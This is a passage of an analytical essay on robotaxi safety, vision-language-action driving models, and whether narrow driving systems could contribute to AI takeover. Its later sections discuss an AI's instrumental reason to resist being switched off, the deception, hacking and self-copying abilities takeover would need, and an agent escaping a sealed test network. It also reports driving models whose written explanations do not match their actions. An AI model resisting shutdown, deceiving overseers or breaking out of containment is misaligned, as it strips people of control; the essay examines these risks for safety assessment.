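Waymo's account describes an ordinary defect in which the software ranked two conflicting goals wrongly and a change to one component exposed the mistake. The situation was also a familiar one. A stopped school bus has flashing lights and a stop sign, the law specifies how drivers must respond, and any competent list of hazards for an American city would include it. The case therefore does little to support the premise that roads produce situations nobody can list.

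A critic can reply that the error looks like a failure to understand the situation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (January 2026), Koopman points out that a bus with its signals on won't move until the driver shuts the door and turns the signals off. Someone who understands this would see no reason to move out of the bus's way.

People who know they must stop for a school bus loading students still drive past. An Austin official quoted by Koopman said that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, of which 24 went to Waymo. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which a robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", received the answer "No", and drove past. Five other vehicles also passed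 the bus. General understanding was available in all of these cases, from the driver or the remote worker, but it didn't prevent the violation.

Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation is complete. He says many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, so a fault in cars that were already yielding wouldn't explain them. He speculates that the cause may be a move to end-to-end learning, which he expects to work well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. NHTSA hasn't yet determined why the later incidents happened.

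The case does support the premise about testing. Before August, Waymo's cars had the priority-vehicle feature without this behaviour. A change to the prediction software then passed the company's checks and triggered the behaviour. The first attempt to correct it also passed validation, but more incidents followed. Koopman concludes that miles driven on earlier software are poor evidence about the current version. He demands that Waymo treat stopped school buses as outside the ODD, and keep away from them, until it can show that the cars handle them properly. A supporter of bounded certification could make the same demand.

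### Recognising a strange situation and stopping

Supporters of bounded certification reply that a car doesn't have to understand a strange situation if it can recognise that the situation is strange and stop safely. This would make most of the argument unnecessary. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), a Streetsblog USA opinion piece, proposes it as a regulatory standard. Makers would have to show that a vehicle detects situations outside its "normal playbook", takes a safe default action and gives authorised people a reliable way to intervene.

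One response would then cover an unlimited number of situations, from a fallen tree to an escaped horse. The fourth premise becomes much weaker, because safety no longer depends on a human driver's ability to improvise, although passengers lose some time.

Critics answer that recognising strangeness may require general understanding. Out-of-distribution detection will probably flag a mattress in the road, but it won't flag a thief carefully disguised as a road worker, or the motorcycle at the red light in Karachi. These scenes look ordinary, and a driver finds them suspicious only by considering what the people in them intend. The school-bus fault was similar. According to Waymo, the cars identified the bus and were yielding to it, then moved off because they misjudged who was in whose way.

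The maker could compensate by having the car stop at the slightest doubt. Some rules of this sort cause little disruption, such as Koopman's suggestion that a robotaxi treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Stopping for every doubt would be disruptive. Suppose, hypothetically, that one scene in 10,000 is strange, and a detector flags nine in ten of those but also wrongly flags one ordinary scene in 1,000. In a million scenes, it will flag 90 strange ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so the car will make about eleven needless stops for each useful one. A less sensitive detector would reduce the needless stops but miss more of the strange scenes.

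Needless stops are sometimes dangerous. The Cruise robotaxi stopped mid-turn because of uncertainty in its software, which put it in the path of the Prius. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, robotaxis blocked intersections in the same city on 4 July 2026 as a crowd of more than 100,000 went home from the waterfront fireworks, delaying some people by over three hours. At least two robotaxis also drove over exploding fireworks when they should have stopped sooner.

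In July 2026 NHTSA reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews by driving into active scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. In a letter to developers, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that he wanted solutions by the end of the month.

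Morrison's wording supports both sides. It undercuts any company that excuses these failures as freak events. But if emergency scenes are common, developers can collect examples, write requirements and test against them. "Functional insufficiency" is also ISO 21448's term for the design weaknesses it covers. There are also far fewer bad places to stop than strange events that might cause a car to stop. A maker can list railway crossings, intersections and fire-station exits, and program the car to move clear of them before stopping. It will have more trouble with a stop that is harmful only because of what people nearby are trying to do, such as get a stretcher through. For those cases, the reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

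### What driverless services have changed

In 2019 Brooks could write that every autonomous vehicle being tried out on public roads still had a human minder on board. By August 2026 Waymo was running nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, and Streetsblog USA cites an independent study in which they had far fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Since no robotaxi has anything close to AGI, the claim that only AGI can drive safely is very hard to maintain for city streets within an ODD. (The companies do employ remote staff to help cars that get stuck.)

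The services have also weakened the premise about reasoning. Many times a second, driverless cars predict what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do, and they mostly do it well enough without understanding them as a person would. A critic now has to point to particular situations where such prediction fails. The best candidates are those in which people depart from the usual rules for a reason, as they do at a fire or when a police officer directs traffic.

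The premises about open-endedness and testing have held up better. A larger fleet encounters more unusual events, and Waymo's software mishandled both the fireworks and the school buses after the company had judged it fit for the road. No Level 5 service exists, so nobody has tested whether a car needs AGI, or something near it, to drive anywhere a person can.

It is also unclear how narrow the successful systems' capabilities are. Koopman describes Waymo as "cagey" about how far it has moved to end-to-end learning, and we can't tell from how well its cars drive. Robotaxis show that a machine can drive in a city without general human intelligence, but a model trained only on driving might not do as well.

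## The case for building driving systems from general-purpose models

Developers who build on general-purpose models accept much of what the critics say about rare situations. They conclude that if safe driving sometimes depends on knowing about things other than driving, a developer should start from a model that has already learned about them.

Advocates of this approach start from the fact that even a large driving dataset contains few examples of unusual events. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained and tested on 80,000 hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, that would be about 2.4 million miles, so an event that happens once in a million miles would appear two or three times. A network that learns by imitation would have almost no examples of it to learn from. The web, which general-purpose models are trained on, has many pictures and descriptions of fires, floods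 and police officers.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. If the lanes around it are clear, a planner that checks only for free space would drive past, but a vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A Waymo talk by Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, gives a more routine example, in which a model works out from a parking sign whether a car may stop there at 4pm on a Wednesday.

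These developers see generality as a means to safer driving, and they want authorities to judge a car by how it drives. Their case therefore depends on whether broad training improves the driving enough to justify the problems it brings.

### From camera images to steering

Alpamayo-R1 is a well-documented vision-language-action model (VLA). It produces a path as follows:

1. The car supplies recent images from two front cameras, a record of its own motion and, optionally, a route instruction such as "turn left".
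2. A vision encoder divides each image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
3. The backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, processes these tokens together with the text and the motion record.
4. The backbone writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is slowing for a stop sign and has to let a black SUV go first. Some VLAs skip this step.
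5. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a trajectory that fits what the backbone has processed. The trajectory has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.
6. Conventional control software steers, brakes and accelerates to follow the trajectory.

The action expert doesn't pick the 64 positions directly. For each tenth of a second it picks an acceleration and a curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn), and fixed equations work out where the car would go:

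> new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.1 s
>
> change in heading = curvature × average speed × 0.1 s

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s² on a bend with a 20-metre radius. A tenth of a second later, it is travelling at 9.8 metres per second and has turned by 0.0495 radians, or just under 3 degrees. However odd the written explanation is, the equations rule out a path on which the car jumps sideways, but they still allow a path into a wall.

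Other VLAs vary this design. The one in *CLEAR* (2026) outputs one set of points for the car's path and another for its speed. A general-purpose backbone can be fairly small. CLEAR's backbone, InternVL3-1B, has roughly a billion parameters, whereas NVIDIA's largest driving model has 34 billion.

### What pretraining supplies and what driving data change

Developers of vision-language-action models first train the vision encoder and the backbone on captioned images, web text and video captions, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). This broad pretraining gives the model a wide range of visual concepts and everyday knowledge, along with the web's biases and errors. The model then learns from recorded demonstrations which actions suit which scenes.

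NVIDIA uses more training stages to get from web data to driving. It trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions and answers about images to teach it physical common sense, and added 100,000 examples about important objects in driving scenes and what the vehicle should do next. It then trained the model on recorded driving to produce trajectories.

NVIDIA then trained the model to give reasons, using 700,000 video clips with written explanations. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, wrote most of these explanations, and people checked or wrote about a tenth. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA scored the quality of the explanation, how well it matched the trajectory, and the trajectory itself.

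The model learns to drive from driving data, using concepts it acquired in pretraining. This does not show how many unrelated skills it retains after that training.

### What the companies say they use

In Waymo's cars, a sensor fusion encoder rapidly processes data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the scene. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

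Waymo doesn't let its vision-language model drive by itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness, and says the company's own model supplies semantic "hints". In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter".

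An assessor could not simply read all of these hints, because the vision-language model outputs embeddings (long lists of numbers) as well as text and rationales, as a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows.

The full models are too big to run in the car, so Waymo distils them by training smaller "student" networks to reproduce what a large "teacher" does. It also builds its simulator and its "Critic", which looks for bad driving, from the same foundation model as the driver. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But if the shared model represents a type of scene incorrectly, the driver, simulator and critic may all have the same error.

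Waymo has also built EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that plans a path directly from camera images, a route command and text. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, because stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record.

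NVIDIA develops its Alpamayo models for other companies to use. It said in January 2026 that they would serve as teacher models "rather than running directly in-vehicle". One reason is that the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super needs more than 70 gigabytes of memory in its tested seven-camera set-up, and NVIDIA's in-car computer has 64.

On a page updated in August, NVIDIA said it expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. This conflicts with Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026), which reported in January that the technology would reach the Mercedes-Benz CLA within three months. NVIDIA's statement is more reliable because it is later and concerns the company's own product. NVIDIA has let Alpamayo-R1 drive a test car on city streets. It reports that nobody had to intervene, but doesn't say how far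 the car drove.

For Wayve and Tesla, the evidence comes from press coverage in Axios, which describes both as developing end-to-end networks that the companies say can reason like people. A developer could build such a network from a general-purpose model or train it only on driving, and the description doesn't show which approach either company took. Wayve wrote LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes for testing vision-language models, but this doesn't show that such a model drives its cars.

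| Company | Role of the general-purpose model on the road | Role in training and simulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advises the planner | Basis of the driver, simulator and critic | Company claim (Waymo) |
| NVIDIA | Has driven a test car; distilled versions due in production cars | Teaches smaller models, labels data, grades driving | Company claim (NVIDIA) |
| Wayve | Unclear; end-to-end network | Unclear | Press account (Axios) |
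| Tesla | Unclear; end-to-end network | Unclear | Press account (Axios) |

None of these sources independently measures what a general-purpose model adds. According to company figures reported by Tsui, Waymo's cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than human drivers over 170 million driverless miles in three categories, such as crashes that set off an airbag. Even an independent crash study would measure the whole car, including its lidar, maps and safety checks, so it could not isolate the Gemini-trained model's contribution.

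### Does written reasoning improve the driving?

Two experiments compare VLAs with and without written reasoning. In the first, *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Bosch Research study, tested a VLA called SimLingo on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator that covers 44 kinds of situation. The researchers ran each route repeatedly, both with SimLingo writing about the scene before choosing a path and with it choosing a path directly.

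Writing improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. SimLingo completed 67.3% of routes successfully when it always wrote. Choosing the better mode for each route with hindsight would have raised this to 78.4%. The researchers trained a small network to decide from moment to moment whether SimLingo should write, and this version completed 76.2% successfully.

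Writing text can therefore help, but writing it all the time did more harm than good on this benchmark. The complexity of a scene was a poor predictor of whether text would help. The small network also worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different VLA, so the benefit seems to depend on the model as well as the driving situation.

NVIDIA's own experiment is more favourable. NVIDIA trained one version of its model to output only a trajectory and another to write an explanation first. It measured error as the average distance between a human driver's path over six seconds and the closest of six paths the model proposed. When both versions had route information, writing an explanation first reduced the error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on ordinary cases and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on hard ones. The gain was larger on hard cases, as expected if the developers are right.

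This measure is generous, because it scores the best of six proposals and the car can follow only one. NVIDIA therefore also let the two versions drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult scenarios lasting 20 seconds each:

| Result in simulation | Trajectory only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
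| Score counting only close encounters that were the car's fault (km between events) | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The car stayed on the road more often, but the differences in close encounters are well within the margins of error. Four per cent of 75 scenarios is three scenarios. The other vehicles and pedestrians also repeated recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. NVIDIA's August page credits the paper with a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper the 35% reduction is in leaving the road, and close encounters fell by 25%.

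### Does broad pretraining improve it?

Both experiments compare versions that share the same pretrained backbone, so they test the effect of writing text. A developer could test the effect of pretraining by training one network twice on the same driving data, once from pretrained weights and once from scratch. Neither experiment does this, so the evidence on pretraining is indirect.

Some evidence supports the developers. *VLA-R* (2025) reports robust driving in unstructured surroundings from a system that used an unmodified general vision-language model and under two hours of driving data. This suggests that pretraining can make up for scarce driving examples. But the vehicle was a small mobile robot exploring without a destination, which is very different from a car driving in city traffic.

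NVIDIA also publishes scores for reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scores 0.502, and NVIDIA's specialised Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433. General ability apparently helps a model explain unfamiliar scenes, though this benchmark doesn't test whether it would drive through them safely.

Other results show little or no gain from a larger general model. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of Alpamayo 1.5 and was trained on over 40% more hours of driving video. Its error on hard cases is nearly the same, at 0.911 metres against 0.916. Its score in simulation is higher, at 1.50 against 1.37, but the margins of error overlap.

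In separate tests of Alpamayo-R1's design, NVIDIA found that increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the error by 11%, while giving the smallest model twenty times as many driving clips cut it by 14%. More driving data was at least as useful as a much larger general model.

Ling and colleagues also list published results for many systems on Bench2Drive. BevAD, which learned without language labels, succeeded on 72.7% of routes, more than SimLingo. ReCogDrive, a language-based system with at least 2 billion trainable parameters, succeeded on 45.5%. These results show that a system can score well on this benchmark without learning to use language, but they aren't a controlled comparison because the systems used different cameras and training data.

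These findings don't refute the developers' main claim, which concerns situations that nobody listed. A benchmark with 44 known kinds of situation is a poor test of that claim, so it remains largely untested. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey favorable to the approach, still lists robustness in rare situations as an unsolved problem.

### Delay, invented causes and mismatched explanations

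The simplest drawback of generating text while driving is delay. On NVIDIA's test hardware, Alpamayo-R1 took 29 milliseconds to produce a trajectory alone and 99 milliseconds when it wrote an explanation first. A car at 40 mph travels about 1.25 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. This delay is tolerable, but it brings the total close to the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for real-time driving. SimLingo, a research system running in a simulator, needed about 1.4 seconds per decision when it always wrote text, during which a car at 40 mph would travel 25 metres. Writing text selectively reduced the time to 0.55 seconds.

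A more serious problem is that general-purpose models sometimes describe things that aren't there. NVIDIA warns that after learning from example explanations, its model may cite causes that aren't in the scene. It can also miss real ones. In one case, the model described steady traffic on a wet road but left out the construction barriers it needed to steer around. A chatbot's user can ask again after a bad answer, but Thirumalai told Axios that a car has to deal with the consequences.

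Reinforcement learning reduced these errors. NVIDIA had another AI model grade each explanation against a reference on a scale from 0 to 5, and rewarding high grades raised the average from 3.1 to 4.5. The same training exposed a different weakness, which is that a good explanation may not match what the car does. NVIDIA checked whether the manoeuvre in the text was the one in the trajectory:

| Training | Explanation grade (0–5) | Share of cases where text and trajectory match | Average path error |
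|---|---|---|---|
| Example explanations only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus a reward for matching the trajectory | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus a reward for safe trajectories | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When training rewarded only the explanation, the text improved but matched the trajectory less well. In one example, a model not yet rewarded for matching the two wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the trajectory stopped partway and never moved off. With all the rewards, text and trajectory still failed to match in about one case in six, a figure that includes cases where the checking software could not identify the manoeuvre in the text.

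Even when the text and the trajectory describe the same manoeuvre, the stated reason may not be what produced it. The text could give a pedestrian as the reason for braking when the car braked because the vehicle ahead had slowed. Anyone who relied on the text would wrongly expect the car to brake for the next pedestrian on an empty road. NVIDIA promotes these explanations as a way to make driving decisions auditable, but an auditor would need to test them by changing the scene and checking whether the car's behaviour changed as the text implied.

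In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded, disrupted or altered the images that driving VLAs received and recorded how the driving changed. The models depended on some kinds of visual information much more than others, and the pattern differed between predicting a path and controlling a simulated car. An assessor therefore can't assume that a VLA uses everything its cameras show. Li and colleagues add that people can deliberately manipulate a VLA through the images and text it receives.

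### What an assessor would certify

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such a system could be assessed by its behaviour. It presents a partial safety case for using SimLingo in the CARLA simulator. A car that accepts instructions in ordinary language has a new hazard, since a passenger might tell it to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. The safety case has to show that SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions and follows safe ones in nine situations, including lane changes, overtaking and reversing. None of its goals concerns what the language model could do outside driving.

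Developers can defend this limit by pointing to how authorities license human drivers. A driving examiner doesn't ask whether a candidate can pick locks or write computer viruses, because the licence covers only driving.

Developers say that a model's general understanding will help the car in rare situations that nobody tested, but behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody chose. A manufacturer that relies on this understanding in a safety case has to provide evidence for it, and the model's own explanations are not reliable enough.

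The assessor could instead give no credit for generality and require the same proof as for any other driving network. This would treat pretraining as an ordinary engineering choice, which fits the technology-neutral approach of the new UN rules. The maker would still have to show that the car copes with the burning vehicle and the police officer's signals, or stops safely when it can't. The approval would cover how the car drives within its ODD, and the assessor would grant it without examining the model's other abilities.

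## The case that narrow driving systems pose little risk of AI takeover

People concerned mainly about AI takeover worry most about systems that can do many things, and they tend to treat self-driving cars as one of the safer uses of AI. Some would ban the training of more powerful general models worldwide but still let companies train driving models. Their position rests on the claims that an AI system needs broad abilities to threaten human control and that a driving system lacks them.

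### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and now runs the Future of Life Institute, explains the first claim in terms of three properties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre thinks the risk of losing control is concentrated in full AGI, because such a system could replace people instead of helping them and would have every incentive to improve itself further.

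In a podcast interview, Aguirre cited self-driving cars and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as systems with significant autonomy in narrow domains, according to TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a summary that an AI wrote and people edited. The first three rows of the table below are examples from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay. The two robotaxi rows apply his scheme to the designs described earlier.

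| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Robotaxi trained only on driving | High | Low | High, in traffic |
| Robotaxi built on a general-purpose model | High | Depends on what the model retains | High, in traffic |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The ratings are loose, since Aguirre uses AlphaGo as an example of a capable and very controllable system in the essay but as an example of autonomy in the interview.

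Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. Those with two are more widely useful but riskier, and "will require major efforts to manage". A robotaxi that drives well with nobody at the wheel has two, so it falls outside his least problematic group. He also warns that a tool isn't safe merely because it is a tool, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A robotaxi isn't much like either, since it acts on its own but only by driving.

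The management he has in mind resembles bounded certification. He wants guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability for an event, with a reason to believe it. He bases this on the safety cases used in other industries.

The scheme is less reassuring about vision-language-action models. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for a particular task and would have to retrain for a new one. A general-purpose backbone doesn't fit this definition, even if it controls only a car's steering. His argument therefore supports the safety of cars with narrow capabilities more than the safety of cars that are narrow only in their output and operating conditions.

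### Many services instead of one agent

An older argument for the same position is that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, as most writing on superintelligence before 2019 pictured it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that it could instead consist of many services, each performing a task with limited resources in a limited time. Together the services could do anything people wanted, including developing new services, but no single one would need general abilities. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service, and driving a robotaxi would also qualify.

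Many safety researchers think almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and gather resources. In the TWiT interview, Aguirre illustrated this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. By the same logic, a robotaxi taking a passenger to the airport would have a reason to stop anyone from disabling it.

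Drexler answers that this reasoning applies to goals of indefinite scope that concern an indefinite future. A system that developers have optimised for short, self-contained tasks, such as taxi trips, need not acquire such goals, however intelligent it is. A car that left its route to secure its own supply of electricity would do worse at the trips it was trained on, so training should discourage this behaviour.

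How well this answer works depends on what the developer optimises. A planner that learns to match human driving over the next few seconds has a much shorter horizon than software that assigns thousands of cars to passengers to maximise revenue over several years. Drexler accepts that organisations, or AI agents that use services, may pursue resources and self-preservation even if the services do not.

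Drexler and Aguirre also differ on whether broad knowledge is a problem. Good translation requires extensive knowledge of the world, which Drexler cites as evidence that a system can know a great deal and still safely do one task. By this reasoning, a driving model that knows about fires and police officers would be acceptable as long as its task stayed bounded. But anyone who copied the model out of the car could give it a different task.

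### Exemptions for self-driving in two draft treaties

Proposals for international law already reflect the view that driving systems are relatively safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with methods like today's would cause human extinction. A draft treaty published with the book would limit how much computation developers may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

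*Article IV* of the treaty sets the following limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run to a new international agency in advance. The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments must prohibit training.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP.

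The agency could authorise exemptions, which the treaty calls carve-outs, if two-thirds of its Executive Council voted for them. The named examples include self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exemption could give driving developers a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, or allow them to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a fuller version with the same thresholds, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It also names self-driving vehicles as a possible exemption, but replaces the two-thirds vote with a technical body that would grant exemptions, which any member of the Executive Council could veto. The United States and China would be the council's first two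 members, so either could block an exemption for the other's car industry.

The MIRI version is stricter in other ways. Above 10²² FLOP, a training run would normally need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, mentions narrow safety and medical purposes as grounds for special authorisation but doesn't mention driving.

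These are proposals, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will to adopt theirs doesn't yet exist. The two texts share much of their wording, so they aren't independent endorsements of the exemption. They do show that people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic can regard self-driving as an acceptable use of AI. But in their notes on the training limits, Scher and colleagues mainly discuss the numbers and don't explain why driving in particular would qualify for the exemption.

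### How much computation a driving model needs

Waymo has published enough about one family of research models to allow a comparison with these limits. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks to predict how road users would move, using about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The largest network had 118 million parameters. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token in training, and every example contained 849 tokens. One pass through all 541 million examples would therefore cost the largest network about:

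> 118 million × 849 × 541 million × 6 ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is probably too high, because each token passes through only part of the network. Details of a later experiment suggest a similar range. Baniodeh and colleagues fine-tuned every network they tested in simulation with 10¹⁵ FLOP, which they describe as a thousandth of the smallest one's original training compute. Training the smallest therefore took around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and because the training budgets span more than two orders of magnitude, training the largest took somewhat over 10²⁰.

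| Training run or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Waymo's research planners (estimated) | About 10¹⁸ to somewhat over 10²⁰ |
| Reporting begins under both drafts | 10²² |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model (Scher and colleagues) | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini (Aguirre, March 2025) | About 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |

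Even the largest of these planners used between a hundredth and a thirtieth of the computation at which reporting would begin, so their developers wouldn't need an exemption. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²⁰ FLOP in under two hours.

But these research planners are only part of a driving system. They start from a ready-made description of the road and the objects on it, so their computation figures exclude the networks that interpret camera and lidar data. Waymo also has a reason to train larger planners, because Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation fell steadily as training computation increased. By their formulas, using 100 times the computation efficiently would require a network about 18 times as large and about eight times as many examples. That much computation would bring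 a driving-only planner close to the reporting limit.

Models that start from general pretraining reach the limits much sooner. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 34 billion parameters, the size of NVIDIA's largest driving model, would pass 10²² FLOP after about 50 billion tokens, or some 300 million camera images at the 160 tokens per image that Alpamayo-R1 uses. Waymo trains its vision-language model using Gemini, and training a new model of Gemini's class would take more computation than either treaty would allow. *Article II* of the book's treaty, which defines a training run, doesn't mention distillation, so the agency would have to decide whether a small driving model counts by itself or together with the large model it learned from.

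### An inability argument for a driving system

Training computation is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. An assessor who wanted to rule out AI takeover directly could use an inability argument, the part of a safety case which claims that a system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. For a driving system, the argument might run:

The argument that a narrow driving system could not bring about AI takeover by its own actions rests on three premises. The first is that to gain lasting control over people or institutions, an AI system must be able to pursue a plan over a long period, obtain resources and access, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. The second is that the driving model lacks at least one of these abilities, even after a serious effort to elicit it. The third is that nothing else in the car, and nothing connected to it, supplies the missing ability.

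The assessor needs to show only that one of the abilities is missing, provided that takeover would require that ability. Long-term planning is a good candidate, since people would have time to notice and undo any harm done by a system that lacked it. Skill at AI research is a weaker candidate, because a system might gain power without improving itself. The table shows how the evidence could differ between a planner like Waymo's research models and a model built on a general-purpose backbone.

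| Ability | Driving-only planner | Model with a general-purpose backbone | How an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a plan for weeks or months | Absent; it uses 5 seconds of history and predicts 11 seconds ahead | Uncertain | Inspect what the system stores between trips; set the model long tasks |
| Persuading or deceiving people | No language; it can mislead only by how it moves | Probably some, since it can write | Test the model in conversation, including after further training |
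| Breaking into computers and copying itself | Absent; it has seen no code and cannot write any | Depends on the backbone | Give the model software tools and hacking exercises |
| Improving AI systems | Absent | Probably weak in small models | Set programming and research tasks |

For the driving-only planner, an engineer can establish most of this from design documents. The networks that Baniodeh and colleagues trained receive line segments that represent the road, the states of traffic lights and the recent movements of road users, and they produce a sequence of small movements from a fixed list. No sequence of these movements amounts to an email or a computer program, and nothing in the training data would have taught the networks to write one. The networks learn to predict how people react to one another in traffic, but deceiving people would require much more than this.

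Assessors need to experiment on a model with a general-purpose backbone, because it can already read and write. If it failed a hacking exercise, it might lack the skill or the assessor might have prompted it badly, so a serious test would include further training to revive skills that driving data had suppressed. The assessor could also test the backbone before it is trained to drive. Driving data are unlikely to teach hacking, so if the backbone can't hack even with help, that is good evidence that the finished model can't either.

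Conclusions of this kind can go out of date. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10²² FLOP harmless so far, but they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a 10²² FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that previously took 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. An assessor then couldn't approve a new driving model just because older models trained with the same amount of computation were harmless.

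The argument also falls short of Aguirre's standard because it includes no numerical estimate of the probability of AI takeover. For a driving-only planner, that probability is plausibly so small that its exact value doesn't matter. For a large model with a general backbone, an assessor would have test results but no established way to convert them into a probability.

The distinction between the two kinds of model matters, for example, if a developer tests a general-purpose agent's hacking skills on a network that is meant to be sealed off. An agent that can write code and use software tools might find a flaw in the network, get out and break into another company's computers without permission.

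In the robotaxi failures described earlier, cars drove badly on streets where they had permission to be, passing school buses and blocking intersections. None of the accounts describes a driving system that tried to reach other computers or extend its own access. This is weak evidence that such behaviour never occurs, because people compile crash and traffic reports to find bad driving. But a planner that can't write code has no means of breaking into a computer.

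### An exemption describes a use

Critics of the treaty exemptions can object that "self-driving" describes a company's intended use for a model rather than the model's capabilities. If a company received an exemption to train a driving model with 10²⁵ FLOP on web text, video and driving records, the result might be as capable as a leading chatbot.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this beforehand, so they limit the amount of computation instead. Exempting a system because of its application removes that limit without replacing it with another measurable one.

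Defenders of the exemption can reply that the head of the agency would first have to judge the activity safe, and that the agency would oversee any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. In monitored runs, it could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on inspectors examining the model's abilities, so the label "self-driving" contributes little to safety. The small planners that most deserve the label don't need the exemption, and it matters only for models so large that knowing their purpose reveals little about what they can do.

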